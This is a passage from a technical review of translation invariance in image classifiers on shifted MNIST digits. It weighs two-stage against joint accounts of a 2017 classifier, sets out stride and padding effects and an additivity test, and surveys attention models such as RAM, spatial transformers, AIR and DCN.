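A map of accuracy can also have a grid pattern. ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling, which discards position and so should help it recognise shifted objects. But when Biscione and Bowers trained it with objects at one position and tested it across the canvas, its accuracy was low overall and varied in a checkerboard pattern. They cite stride as the usual explanation for such patterns. Adding the same pooling to VGG16 gave about 98% invariance.

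Azulay and Weiss explain why pooling doesn't always remove the effect of stride. If a unit responds only when part of an object is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, a stride of 2 misses the part at every other position, so even the sum over the whole feature map changes as the part moves. The sum changes less if the unit also responds to slightly off-centre parts, because its values at the skipped positions can be worked out from those at the remaining ones. By the sampling theorem, this requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal.

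To measure the effect, they shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel and counted how often a classifier's top answer changed. In one version, they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, which made it resemble a shifted digit. The table gives the results for networks from two software packages.

| Network | Shrunken photo on black | Crop of the original photo |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 18% and 11% | 6% and 5% |
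| ResNet50 | 20% and 29% | 6% and 14% |
| DenseNet121 | 19% (one package) | 7% (one package) |

The networks had trained on crops, not on small pictures surrounded by black, so the larger changes in the first column fit the argument that invariance learned from shifts holds mainly for familiar inputs. Changes also became more frequent with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained readouts on earlier layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time.

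The same effect could make the 2017 classifier's accuracy on small digits rise and fall every 2 or 4 pixels as the digit shifts. If the grid in the maps has the same spacing, accuracy might be higher on the grid than between its points because both follow the stride. This match would look like strong support for detection points even if the classifier had none.

Work on vision transformers confirms that the layers' geometry can make accuracy depend on position. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) modified the XCiT transformer so that shifting the input would produce a matching shift in its features. They smoothed its signals before each reduction in resolution and left out the position embeddings. They then shifted photographs with wrap-around, so that no content was lost and whatever left one side of the image reappeared on the other.

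| Model | Accuracy | Answer unchanged by a random whole-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, standard | 70.4% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, rebuilt | 70.5% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| XCiT-Small, rebuilt | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% |

The rebuilt models' ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so they didn't gain stability by becoming worse classifiers. The result doesn't show which change mattered most, and Michaeli and Soudry also changed the padding at the borders. But it shows that a network can lose 11 to 20 percentage points of accuracy to badly chosen shifts for reasons other than missing an object.

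However, positional effects inside a transformer don't always reduce accuracy. *What DINO saw* (2026) examines DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, by fitting a simple readout that assigns each part of a photograph to a type of object. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. Rolling the image so that it wraps around at the edges lowered the score only from 0.762 to 0.7601. The paper's explanation is that a readout with enough training data learns to ignore positional patterns in the features, while one with little data may not. The 2017 readout had far less varied training data near the edges than in the middle.

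### Borders and padding

Image borders can also reduce accuracy for digits near them. On a black background, zero padding is identical to the background at the first layer. In later layers, a blank area has a constant value that depends on the network's biases, and the zeros padded around it do not match that value.

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced a traffic-light detector's failure to this mismatch. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% in one frame, but a high score when they moved the scene up or down. Given a completely black image, the detector produced feature maps with lines parallel to the borders, which grew thicker and moved inwards from layer to layer. Along one of these lines, it was biased towards predicting "background" whatever the image contained. Mirroring the edge values instead of adding zeros removed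 the blind spot, and retraining with mirrored edges raised a standard detection score from 49.58% to 57%.

The 2017 classifier has too few layers for lines to spread far. If it used one pixel of padding, the mismatch would affect only the outer ring of its second layer, 24 of the 49 positions. The readout has separate weights for those positions and could learn to compensate, since the border is the same in every image, but those are also the weights that were trained least.

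Without padding, the last two rows and columns of pixels may not affect the output. At the far right, a 12-pixel digit would lose almost no ink because its margin is nearly 2 pixels wide, but a 7-pixel digit would lose up to a fifth of the width of its ink.

The affected sides meet in the bottom-right corner, which Grimm and colleagues also held out of training. Some of the fall in accuracy there might therefore have occurred even if the training images had included digits in that corner. Holding out the top-left corner instead would test this. If padding caused part of the fall, the two corners should give different results.

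In deeper networks, borders can affect accuracy far into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, give a simple example of how a network can detect position. A filter whose only non-zero weight is near one edge shifts the image by a pixel or two. An object close to the border it shifts toward is pushed out of the feature map, while an object on the opposite side stays. The maximum over the whole map therefore depends on where the object was, even though the network has no weights tied to particular positions. A ResNet-18 could use this effect to distinguish positions even with 128 pixels of black border around the area containing the objects.

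They also tested whether networks use such information when they shouldn't. The task was to tell whether a red square was left or right of a green one on a black background. In training, one arrangement was always near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. The second test swapped these heights.

| Treatment of the borders | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
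| Usual padding with zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

An accuracy of 0.2% with two classes means that the network relied almost entirely on height. The last two treatments removed that clue, so the networks had to use the colours. Kayhan and van Gemert found that removing positional information helped most when training data were scarce, so the edges of the 2017 images, which few digits covered, are again a likely weak spot. However, the digits in those images were placed at random, so the classifier had no reason to use position as evidence for a class. Its readout could distinguish positions even without information from the borders.

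### Equalising exposure

To separate the effect of detection points from that of exposure, an experimenter has to train all positions equally and then compare accuracy on and between the grid points. Placing the digits at random in a 50 by 50 image achieves this for the middle 28 by 28 block, where every pixel falls inside the digit's box equally often. The block is also 11 pixels from the nearest border, so padding has little influence on most of it. Keeping the 28-pixel image and choosing edge placements more often doesn't quite work, because no set of probabilities makes a 12-pixel box cover every pixel in a 28-pixel row equally.

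The training set should include digits of 7 by 7 pixels as well as larger ones, so that the classifier has already seen small digits when it is tested on them. The experimenter would then make new masks, with noise drawn from the same images, and find the grid points inside the block. With the 10,000 MNIST test digits at each position, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a one-point difference between positions would be easy to detect.

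If uneven exposure caused the 2017 results, accuracy should be nearly constant across the block, and the grid should no longer fade towards the block's edges. If the classifier relies on detection points, it should still be less accurate on small digits between the points than on digits at them. A difference that repeats every 2 or 4 pixels would remain ambiguous, because the stride could also cause it. To distinguish the two causes, the experimenter could add a faint dot of ink at the grid point nearest each digit that falls between points. The dot should trigger detection and raise accuracy if the classifier had failed to detect those digits, but should have no effect or lower accuracy if the digits were just badly aligned with the filters.

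## The two accounts defined and the argument between them

Both the maps and the accuracy tests fit several accounts of the 2017 classifier, and Grimm and colleagues word their own account in two ways. In the introduction, they write that classifiers trained on translated digits first localise a digit and then determine its class. In the results, they write that the classifier first detects a digit "somewhere in the input space" and then directs attention to the region where it found one.

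Detection means deciding whether a digit is present, and localisation means identifying which of the 289 placements it occupies, which takes a little over 8 bits. Every training image contains exactly one digit, so training gave the classifier no reason to compute whether one was present. The location varies from image to image, but the label doesn't depend on it.

### What each account claims

On a strong reading, the two-stage account says that the network has an internal signal for whether or where a digit is present, and that this signal has the same value for a 3 as for an 8 in the same place. The signal would also control how much the evidence from each region counts towards the class, so changing only the signal would make evidence from a different region count.

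The weak reading concerns only inputs and outputs. Ink anywhere in the image could change the answer, but in any one image a single region determines the class. Almost any accurate classifier of translated digits fits this description, because the digit can be anywhere and the rest of the image is blank. The sum of a column of numbers with one non-zero entry has the same property. Any entry could have changed the sum and one entry determines it, but the column can be added up without first finding that entry.

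According to the joint account, the network responds to combinations of shape and position and has no separate signal for position. For example, a vertical stroke in the upper left adds one set of amounts to the ten class scores, and the same stroke in the lower right adds another set, which the network learned separately.

A third possibility is that the same filters run over the whole image and the network adds up their responses regardless of where they occur. Such a network identifies a digit without keeping its position. Class activation maps come from networks of this kind, which end in global average pooling. Zhou and colleagues used these maps to draw boxes around objects in photographs. For 57% of the photographs, at least one of five guesses had both the right label and a box in the right place, although training included no boxes. The boxes came from the feature maps before pooling,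 whereas the labels came from the sum over all positions. So a map can locate an object even if the network doesn't use the location to identify it.

The table gives the simplest formula for each account. Here x is the image, xₚ is the patch of x inside the receptive field at position p, e is the evidence that a patch provides for one class, and b is a constant.

| Account | Score for one class | What sets it apart |
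|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, strong reading | b + Σₚ aₚ(x) · e(xₚ) | The gate aₚ depends on the whole image and is the same for all ten classes |
| Joint | b + Σₚ eₚ(xₚ) | Each position has its own rule for turning a patch into evidence |
| Pooled | b + Σₚ e(xₚ) | All positions share one rule |

Pooling allows a network to ignore position but doesn't force it to. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, put a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained networks ending in global average pooling to report which cell it was in. The networks used different feature maps for different places and reached 100% accuracy on every grid tried, up to 7 by 7 cells. When the researchers shuffled the order of the pooled values, location accuracy on the largest grid fell to between 21% and 24%, while accuracy at naming the object fell much less, from about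 83% to between 66% and 71%. The 100% accuracy doesn't show that a digit classifier normally keeps track of position, because the researchers trained those networks specifically to report location.

### The 2017 argument, premise by premise

Grimm and colleagues don't set out their reasoning formally, but it seems to rest on four premises: the mask shows what the classifier uses, the grid serves to detect the digit, the patch serves to identify it, and two uses imply two successive phases.

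The mask depends on the noise and comes from a second network that is shared across all images, so it may show things the classifier doesn't use. A defender can fairly answer that if the classifier's output is preserved when pixels are replaced with noise, the classifier didn't need those pixels, at least with that noise. But this doesn't account for the fact that only the mask network has to draw a patch around the digit, which requires locating it. Each of the mask network's hidden units receives the whole image, so the network is well equipped to do this. The localisation clearly visible in the maps could therefore be happening in the mask network and not in the classifier.

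The second premise is that the grid serves detection, but the noise and the stride could also explain the grid. Grimm and colleagues describe the classifier's outputs as the probability of each digit being present, but the ten probabilities must sum to 1, so they cannot indicate that an image contains no digit, or two. The best defense of the premise is that networks often compute intermediate quantities that no label refers to, such as edges, and a presence signal could be one of them. However, this classifier's readout could do very little with such a signal, as the derivation below shows.

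Both accounts are consistent with the patch helping to identify the digit. But the digit's ink is also the only evidence of where the digit is, so the patch could look the same whether the classifier used those pixels to locate the digit, to identify it, or to do both at once. The patch therefore can't be assigned to the second phase alone.

Even if the first three premises are true, they don't imply two phases. A mask is a single image with no order in time, and the column of figures has both kinds of dependence without any phases. A defender could reply that a network's layers run one after another, so an early layer could detect a digit before a later one identifies it. But the strong reading also requires the early signal to control what the later layers do with each region. Without that control, only the weak reading is left. It is probably true, but it means little more than that digits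 can appear anywhere and that their ink determines their class.

### What the 2017 classifier can compute

The list of layers in the paper's appendix is enough to work out whether the classifier can gate one region by another. The derivation below is not in any source named here, but it applies a general result from *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017). Two inputs interact if the output can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of them, as with the product x₁x₂. Tsang and colleagues prove that inputs can interact only if they feed a common hidden unit, so paths that first meet in the final weighted sum create no interaction.

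In the 2017 classifier, the final weighted sum comes directly after the second convolutional layer. Let fₖ(xₚ) be the value of the layer's feature map k at position p, and let wₚₖ be the readout weight that connects this value to one class. The score for that class is then

s(x) = b + Σₚ Σₖ wₚₖ fₖ(xₚ)

All the rectifiers are inside fₖ, which depends only on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, and the weights wₚₖ are fixed after training. Each position's contribution therefore depends only on its own patch. If a stroke in one corner raises the score for the digit 7 by 2 points, it does so regardless of what is in the opposite corner.

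This classifier therefore cannot have strong gating between distant positions, because the gate aₚ(x) would have to change with ink outside the patch at p. Two pixels at least 10 rows or 10 columns apart never share a second-layer unit. For a digit in a corner of the image, at least 343 of the 784 pixels (44%) are too far away to affect how the classifier uses any pixel in the digit's box. A grid of detection points covering the image could not, as a whole, direct attention to that digit.

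Gating is still possible within a single receptive field, where one stroke can suppress the response to a neighbouring stroke. For a digit in the middle of the image, every pixel is close enough to some part of the box that distance alone doesn't rule out an interaction. So the strong reading could still hold on a small scale, with each patch partly controlling its own evidence.

A presence signal would be of little use to this readout even if the second layer computed one. The readout can only add a multiple of the signal to each class score, which doesn't select a region. If it adds the same amount v to all ten scores, every exponential in the final function is multiplied by eᵛ, the factor cancels, and the probabilities don't change. If it adds different amounts, the signal favours some digits over others regardless of which digit is in the image.

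The formula has a separate weight for each position, so it is the joint account's formula. The pooled account is the special case in which training has made each feature's weights equal at all positions. Only the trained weights could show how close the classifier came to that case, and the paper doesn't report them.

The derivation also doesn't determine which shapes the features respond to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team, states that the team knew of no mechanistic account of how even very simple networks classify MNIST. Without a hidden layer, each pixel supports or inhibits each class, but a single hidden layer makes the network hard to understand. The team applied dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activations into a larger set of patterns with only a few active at a time, to fully connected networks with one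 to three layers. The patterns resembled templates of whole digits rather than separate strokes or loops, often with several templates for different ways of drawing the same digit. The team wasn't sure whether these were real features of the network or just clusters of similar images. In the 2017 classifier, no second-layer unit covers a whole digit box, so a template for the full box could exist only in the readout weights.

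### Two digits in opposite corners

The derivation leads to an exact test. Put one 7 by 7 digit in the top-left corner and another in the bottom-right corner. They are 14 pixels apart horizontally and vertically, so no second-layer unit's field touches both. Without padding, each box affects four second-layer positions, and with one pixel of padding it affects nine, but the two sets never overlap. For every class, the scores must therefore satisfy

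s(both) − s(blank) = [s(left) − s(blank)] + [s(right) − s(blank)]

*How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) calls a function with this property additively separable, meaning that f(x) = g(x_U) + h(x_V) for two groups of inputs U and V. Here U is the top-left box, V is the bottom-right box, and all other pixels stay blank.

The digits have to be small. If two 12-pixel digits were in opposite corners, the receptive field of the central second-layer unit would reach into both boxes, so the equation might hold only approximately.

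The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The last two rows are for networks with a gate. One gate selects the top-left region whenever both regions contain a digit, and the other gives each region half its usual weight.

| Image and network | Score for 3 | Score for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A 3 in the top left | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| A 7 in the bottom right | −0.5 | 5.3 |
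| Both digits, 2017 design | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Both digits, gate selects the top left | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Both digits, gate splits evenly | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The test is informative only for networks that could fail it, and the 2017 classifier could not, because its design forces the scores to add up. The 3 adds 6 points to its own class and the 7 takes 1 away, so the score for 3 must be 5.5. If someone ran the test on that classifier and the scores failed to add up, beyond rounding errors, the cause would be a mistake in the code or in the published list of layers.

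It has to use scores, not probabilities. If we leave out the other eight classes, the probability of a 3 falls from 99% to 31% when the 7 appears. This drop comes entirely from dividing by the sum over classes, though it looks like competition for attention. If only probabilities are available, we can use the logarithm of the ratio between two of them, which equals the difference between their scores. Those differences must also add up.

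A network can fail the test without having a gate. Suppose it ends in global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map. If one digit produces a value of 5 and the other a value of 4, the two together produce 5, not 9. Zhou and colleagues point out that low values outside the strongest region don't affect a maximum. The scores then don't add up, even though the network has no signal for presence or location.

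A gate in the strong sense would leave a more specific pattern. Because the gate is the same for all classes, the joint change in each class's score should equal α times the first digit's change plus β times the second digit's, with α and β fixed across classes. In the table, α and β are both 1 for the 2017 design, 1 and 0 for the selective gate, and ½ and ½ for the even split. The ten scores give ten equations in two unknowns, which leaves eight to check the fit. Max pooling would usually not fit, because it can keep one feature from the left digit and another from the right.

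The test can also miss a gate. If the gate responds only to the presence of a digit and one digit opens it fully, a second digit can't open it further, so the scores add up. Repeating the test with one digit drawn very faintly would reveal such a gate. The faint digit would have little effect alone, because it would barely open the gate, and a larger effect once the bold digit had opened it. In the 2017 classifier, the faint digit's effect must be the same in both cases.

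Brendel and Bethge (2019) come closest to this test in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets average the class evidence from small patches of a photograph, so the effects of changing well-separated parts add up exactly. For such a network, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of one. Even so, a BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accurate classification evidently doesn't require one region to gate a distant one, even for pictures far more complex than digits on a blank background.

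### A task that cannot do without gating

Some tasks require a classifier to do more than add up evidence from different parts of the image. In *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021), each image contains four MNIST digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the label: the upper right for 0 to 3, the lower left for 4 to 6, and the lower right for 7 to 9. A classifier that only adds up evidence can't solve this task if the digits are far enough apart that no unit's receptive field touches two of them. Four images with the same lower-right digit are enough to prove this.

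| Image | Pointer | Upper right | Lower left | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Images A and D together contain the same digits in the same places as images B and C together. In an additive classifier, the class 1 score minus the class 2 score, summed over A and D, must therefore equal the same difference summed over B and C. But if the classifier got all four images right, the first sum would be positive and the second negative, so it must get at least one wrong.

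Two common deep convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, reached 100% accuracy on new images of this kind. Deep networks can therefore learn to use one region to determine which other region matters when the task requires it. Naming a single digit on a blank background doesn't require this, so success at that task is not evidence of gating.

The networks also learned something narrower than a general procedure for following a pointer. Zhang and colleagues retrained them without certain digits in certain positions, for instance without any 1, 2 or 3 in the upper right. Accuracy on the training images was still 100%, but on the held-out combinations it fell below chance. When the pointer was 0, the networks gave very low scores to the labels 1 to 3, because that pointer had never occurred with those labels in training. A network with a separate step that identified the selected digit by the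 same rule in every position would have classified the held-out combinations correctly.

### A blank image, a scribble and an untrained position

Testing a network on a blank image doesn't separate the two accounts. Every network gives a blank image some fixed set of ten probabilities, but training never included one, so nothing determined what those probabilities should be. With a strong gate, no region would pass, and the output would depend only on the network's constants. These may favour one digit, so even a confident answer would be compatible with the two-stage account.

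A scribble looks more promising. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to maximise the confidence of a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. Within 50 generations, they had images for every digit that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence, although people would see only static. A second method, which favours regular patterns, also gave unrecognisable images, but those labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars and those labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. The result excludes only a detector that responds solely to real digits, which would presumably have stopped these images. A detector that responded to any ink would have let them through.

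Repeating a pattern within an image is a more revealing test. Nguyen and colleagues took images that repeated one pattern many times and removed some of the copies. In many cases, the confidence of a network trained on photographs fell a little, as it should if the classifier is additive. Suppose one fragment of a 2 gives the correct class a score two points higher than each of the other nine, and so a probability of 45%. If six such fragments are far enough apart and contribute equally, the lead grows to 12 points and the probability to 99.99%. With a gate that selected one region, the probability would stay near 45%. This experiment is feasible with the 2017 design, because the 28-pixel image has room for nine fragments 3 pixels wide that share no second-layer units. However, the fragments would not contribute equally, because the readout weights differ between positions.

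Testing a digit in an untrained position distinguishes the accounts better. The pooled account predicts success, apart from small effects of stride and padding. The joint account predicts failure, because the readout weights for that position are untrained. The strong two-stage account predicts success if the detector works in that position and passes the region to a shared identification step. So failure in the held-out corner is consistent with both the joint account and a two-stage classifier whose detector doesn't work there. As with the letters missing from one quadrant, the better clue is whether some digits fail more than others.

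Success is ambiguous too, because accuracy alone doesn't show how a network achieved it. Biscione and Bowers distinguish between classifying new examples at positions where the network trained and classifying an object at new positions after training at only one. They call the second ability online invariance. In their experiments, networks that had first trained on ImageNet were always better at it than networks that started from random weights, even on simple items such as digits. Biscione and Bowers suggest that random cropping during ImageNet training taught the networks about shifts. But training on one set of shifted items didn't always help with others. For example, training on MNIST digits helped with a set of ten fixed images of 3D objects, but not with pictures of clothing. The networks could have achieved these results by using a gate or by learning nearly equal weights at every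 position for familiar kinds of shape.

### Networks the derivation does not cover

The additive formula no longer applies once any unit before the readout depends on both distant regions. A rectifier can then act as a gate. Suppose a unit receives evidence e from one region and a signal d that is 1 if the digit is present and 0 if it isn't. If the unit computes the rectified value of e + 10d − 10, evidence of 3 passes unchanged when d is 1. When d is 0, the sum is −7, which an ordinary rectifier turns into 0. If d comes from units that cover the whole image, one region can control whether evidence from another passes through.

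A fully connected hidden layer lets a classifier gate distant regions. The convolutional network that Mnih and colleagues trained on translated digits had 256 fully connected units between its single convolutional layer and the output, so the derivation doesn't apply to it. The derivation also doesn't apply to the photograph classifier in the 2017 paper, which has fully connected layers of 384 and 192 units before its readout. Therefore, of that paper's two image classifiers, only the one for digits can't gate distant regions.

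Extra convolutional layers have the same effect, even if the readout remains a weighted sum. A third layer with the same filter size and stride would have receptive fields 22 pixels wide, enough to reach both digits in the corner test. In vision transformers, distant patches can interact from the first attention layer on, and attention to a second digit reduces attention to the first.

All of these networks could contain a gate, but a network may not use every computation its design allows. To measure how much distant regions interact in practice, Brendel and Bethge divided photographs into squares and replaced about a quarter of them with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. They then correlated the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16, which has fully connected layers, showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while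 deeper and more accurate networks showed more. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be perfect if a gate halved the joint effect in every photograph. A search for gates should therefore also check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

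## Networks built to find the digit before reading it

An ordinary network may contain a gate, a signal that controls which region's evidence counts, but finding one takes work. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this search in three designs from 2014 to 2016 by building the digit's location into the network as a few explicit numbers. Drawing the crop that these numbers define gives a map that is part of the computation, without a mask network or replacement noise. *A Controller-Recognizer Framework*, by Moczulski, Xu and colleagues, describes the first two designs as a controller that sets how the image is adjusted and a recogniser that classifies the result.

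### The recurrent attention model

The recurrent attention model, or RAM, is the earliest of the three, and Mnih and colleagues created the translated-digit task for it. A recurrent network runs the same layers several times and carries a list of numbers, its state, from one run to the next. RAM's state has 256 numbers, and each run processes one crop of the image, called a glimpse.

For each glimpse of a 60 by 60 image, RAM takes three squares, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, centred on the current location. It shrinks the two larger squares to 12 by 12, so the glimpse is sharp in the middle and blurred further out. The glimpse contains 432 numbers, compared with 3,600 pixels in the full image. The network combines the glimpse with the coordinates of its location and uses the result to update the state. One layer then turns the new state into a pair of coordinates, and RAM picks the next location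 at random near that point. After the last glimpse, another layer turns the state into probabilities for the ten digits.

The training data contain no locations. Choosing a random point has no useful derivative, so Mnih and colleagues trained the location layer by trial and error. The network receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the choices that preceded rewards more likely. The other layers learn from the correct label in the usual way.

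RAM uses the same state to store evidence about the class and to choose the next location, so finding the digit and identifying it are not separate phases. Where the network crops next can depend on which digit the evidence favours so far. Mnih and colleagues tested RAM on centred digits with glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels, too small to contain a whole digit. The error fell from 3.79% with two glimpses to 1.07% with seven, so the network must have identified digits by combining several partial crops.

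The next table gives the percentage of shifted digits that each network misclassified. The figures come from the published conference paper, and most are lower than those in the preprint. The error rates given earlier for the ordinary networks came from the preprint. The clutter consists of four 8-by-8-pixel pieces of other digits in the smaller images and eight in the larger ones.

| Network | 60 by 60 | 60 by 60, cluttered | 100 by 100, cluttered |
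|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 64 units per layer | 6.42% | 28.58% | – |
| Fully connected, 256 units per layer | 2.63% | 11.96% | – |
| Convolutional | 1.62% | 8.09% | 14.35% |
| RAM, 4 glimpses | 1.54% | 4.96% | 9.41% |
| RAM, 6 glimpses | 1.22% | 4.08% | 8.31% |
| RAM, 8 glimpses | 1.2% | 4.04% | 8.11% |
| RAM, 8 random glimpses | – | 14.4% | 28.4% |

RAM's advantage over the convolutional network is small on a blank background and much larger with clutter. Mnih and colleagues suggest that RAM can ignore clutter by leaving it out of its crops. All the networks except the larger fully connected one have roughly the same number of weights, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

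However, the ordinary networks were weak. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called their results "not representative", because both kinds of network had done better on ordinary MNIST elsewhere. The convolutional network has only one convolutional layer, with a stride of 5, so its features move exactly with the digit for only one shift in 25.

### The spatial transformer

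*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the series of random glimpses with a single crop that a network can learn to place by ordinary gradient descent. A small localisation network receives the whole image and outputs the numbers that define the crop. In the simplest version, these are a scale s and the horizontal and vertical positions tₓ and t_y of the crop's centre.

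These numbers define a sampling grid, which gives the point in the original image where each pixel of the crop gets its value. If coordinates run from −1 at the left and top edges to 1 at the right and bottom, the rule for the horizontal coordinate is

x in the image = s · (x in the crop) + tₓ

and the vertical rule has the same form. Suppose a 28-pixel digit frame occupies the top-left corner of a 60-pixel image. The right crop then has s = 28/60, or 0.467, and tₓ = t_y = −0.533. The crop's left edge, at −1, maps to −1 in the image, and its right edge, at 1, maps to −0.067, which is 28 pixels from the left. The classifier would receive the digit filling its frame, as in the original MNIST.

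Sampling points usually fall between pixels, so each value in the crop is a weighted average of the nearest pixels, with closer ones weighted more. These weights change smoothly as the crop moves. The classifier's error therefore has a derivative with respect to s, tₓ and t_y, so the localisation network can learn from class labels alone. If a crop contained only blank background, moving it slightly would change nothing, and training could not correct it. Jaderberg and colleagues initialise the crop to cover the whole image so that training does not start with a blank one.

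The tests used two kinds of shifted digit. In one, each digit was on a 60 by 60 canvas with six 6 by 6 fragments of other digits. In the other, digits on a 42 by 42 canvas were also rotated by up to 45 degrees and rescaled. Every network had about 400,000 weights, and the errors are averages over three training runs.

| Network | 60 by 60, shifted, cluttered | 42 by 42, shifted, rotated, rescaled |
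|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Spatial transformer, then fully connected | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Spatial transformer, then convolutional | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The transformer helped the fully connected network most, which makes sense because that network has no other built-in way to reuse what it learns at one position. The plain convolutional network, which has two convolutional layers at stride 1, each followed by max pooling, had an error of 3.5%, lower than RAM's 4.04% on images of the same size. The clutter is different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of ordinary network matters about as much as the glimpses did.

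In a separate experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues measured how accurately a transformer can locate digits. They trained it to find crops that resembled each other in sets of 100 images of the same digit, each on an 84 by 84 canvas. A location counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true frames was more than half of the total area they covered. The transformer located every digit correctly without clutter and between 75% and 93% of digits with it. These results don't apply to the classifiers in the table, which had a different training objective, but their predicted locations could be compared with the true ones in the same way.

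A spatial transformer can crop a network's feature maps instead of its input. In *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance*, Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) proved that transforming feature maps can undo a shift but generally not a rotation or a change of scale. Suppose one feature map responds to the letter W and another to M. Turning a W upside down moves the response from the first map to the second, and rotating the maps can't move it back. In their experiments on MNIST and two other datasets, transforming feature maps worked well for shifts but less well for rotations and scaling. They also note that the design doesn't guarantee a correct location, because the localisation network has to learn it from data.

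### Attend, Infer, Repeat

A network needs more than one crop to read several digits. Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks to add two digits that moved independently. A fully connected network with one spatial transformer got 18.5% of the sums wrong, compared with 14.7% for a convolutional network. Using two transformers reduced the error to 5.8%, but the designer has to fix the number of transformers in advance.

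*Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016) introduced AIR, a recurrent network that outputs the number of objects in an image and describes them one at a time. At each step, it first outputs a presence variable, which is 1 if there is another object to describe and 0 if there isn't. If the variable is 1, AIR outputs three numbers for the object's scale and position, which a spatial transformer uses to crop the image. Another part of the network turns the crop into an appearance code of 50 numbers. AIR stops at the first 0, so the number of 1s is its object count.

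AIR learned from unlabeled images by redrawing them. A decoder turns each appearance code into a small picture and adds it to a blank canvas at the inferred location. Training rewards a close match between the canvas and the original image but penalizes each additional object, so describing two digits separately is worthwhile only if it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty.

Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images of 50 by 50 pixels, each containing zero, one or two non-overlapping digits. They report that it learned to count and locate the digits accurately. AIR encodes digits without classifying them, so it has no error rate to compare with those of RAM or the spatial transformer. Classifiers given its codes learned to add two digits, or to tell whether they were in ascending order, from only a fraction of the labelled images.

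Experiments with AIR also give some evidence on whether its search order depends on digit class. Eslami and colleagues trained it three times from different random starts and plotted where the first and second crops fell. The patterns differed between runs, and they concluded that the order depended on position, not on which digit was where. This is close to what the strong two-stage account requires of a location signal. In their experiments with 3D table-top scenes, however, the order seemed to depend more on the type of object, so whether an explicit location is independent of identity can vary with the task.

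After training on images with up to two digits, AIR was effectively unable to count three digits. Eslami and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent part, which had learned to stop after at most two. A variant that subtracts the digits already drawn before searching for the next one counted three digits much better.

### Stronger networks with and without a crop

*DRAW* (2015) improved on RAM's results. It made the glimpses differentiable, so training no longer needed trial and error. Although it used only one 12 by 12 patch per glimpse, while RAM used four at different zooms, it lowered the error on 100 by 100 pixel images of cluttered digits to 4.18% with four glimpses and 3.36% with eight.

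Almahairi, Ballas and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Capacity Networks*, used the same task to compare glimpses with better ordinary networks. Their own Dynamic Capacity Network (DCN) first runs a small network over the whole image. It then computes a gradient map of how strongly each region affects the uncertainty of the small network's answer. The classifier uses this map as its attention map, selecting the eight highest-rated patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, for a larger network to process. The larger network's features replace the small network's features in those patches before the final classification.

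| Network, 100 by 100 cluttered digits | Error |
|---|---|
| RAM, 8 glimpses | 8.11% |
| DRAW, 8 glimpses | 3.36% |
| Cheap network alone | 3.69% |
| Expensive network alone | 1.70% |
| DCN, without extra training term | 1.71% |
| DCN, with extra training term | 1.39% |

The low-compute and high-compute networks are ordinary convolutional networks that end in global max pooling, and neither explicitly locates the digit. Even the low-compute network clearly beat RAM, and the high-compute one had about half DRAW's error. A network can evidently do well on cluttered, shifted digits without a separate localisation step.

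DCN had the lowest error, which Almahairi and colleagues attribute to its ability to focus on the digit and ignore clutter. But without the extra training term that makes the smaller network's features resemble the larger network's, DCN selected patches in the same way and did no better than the larger network alone. The clearer benefit of selecting patches is speed, since DCN needs 27.7 million multiplications per image, compared with 84.5 million for the larger network alone.

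DCN also reverses the order that Grimm and colleagues propose. It must make a rough prediction of the digit before it can select the patches, because it computes the map from the uncertainty of that prediction.

### Overwriting the location

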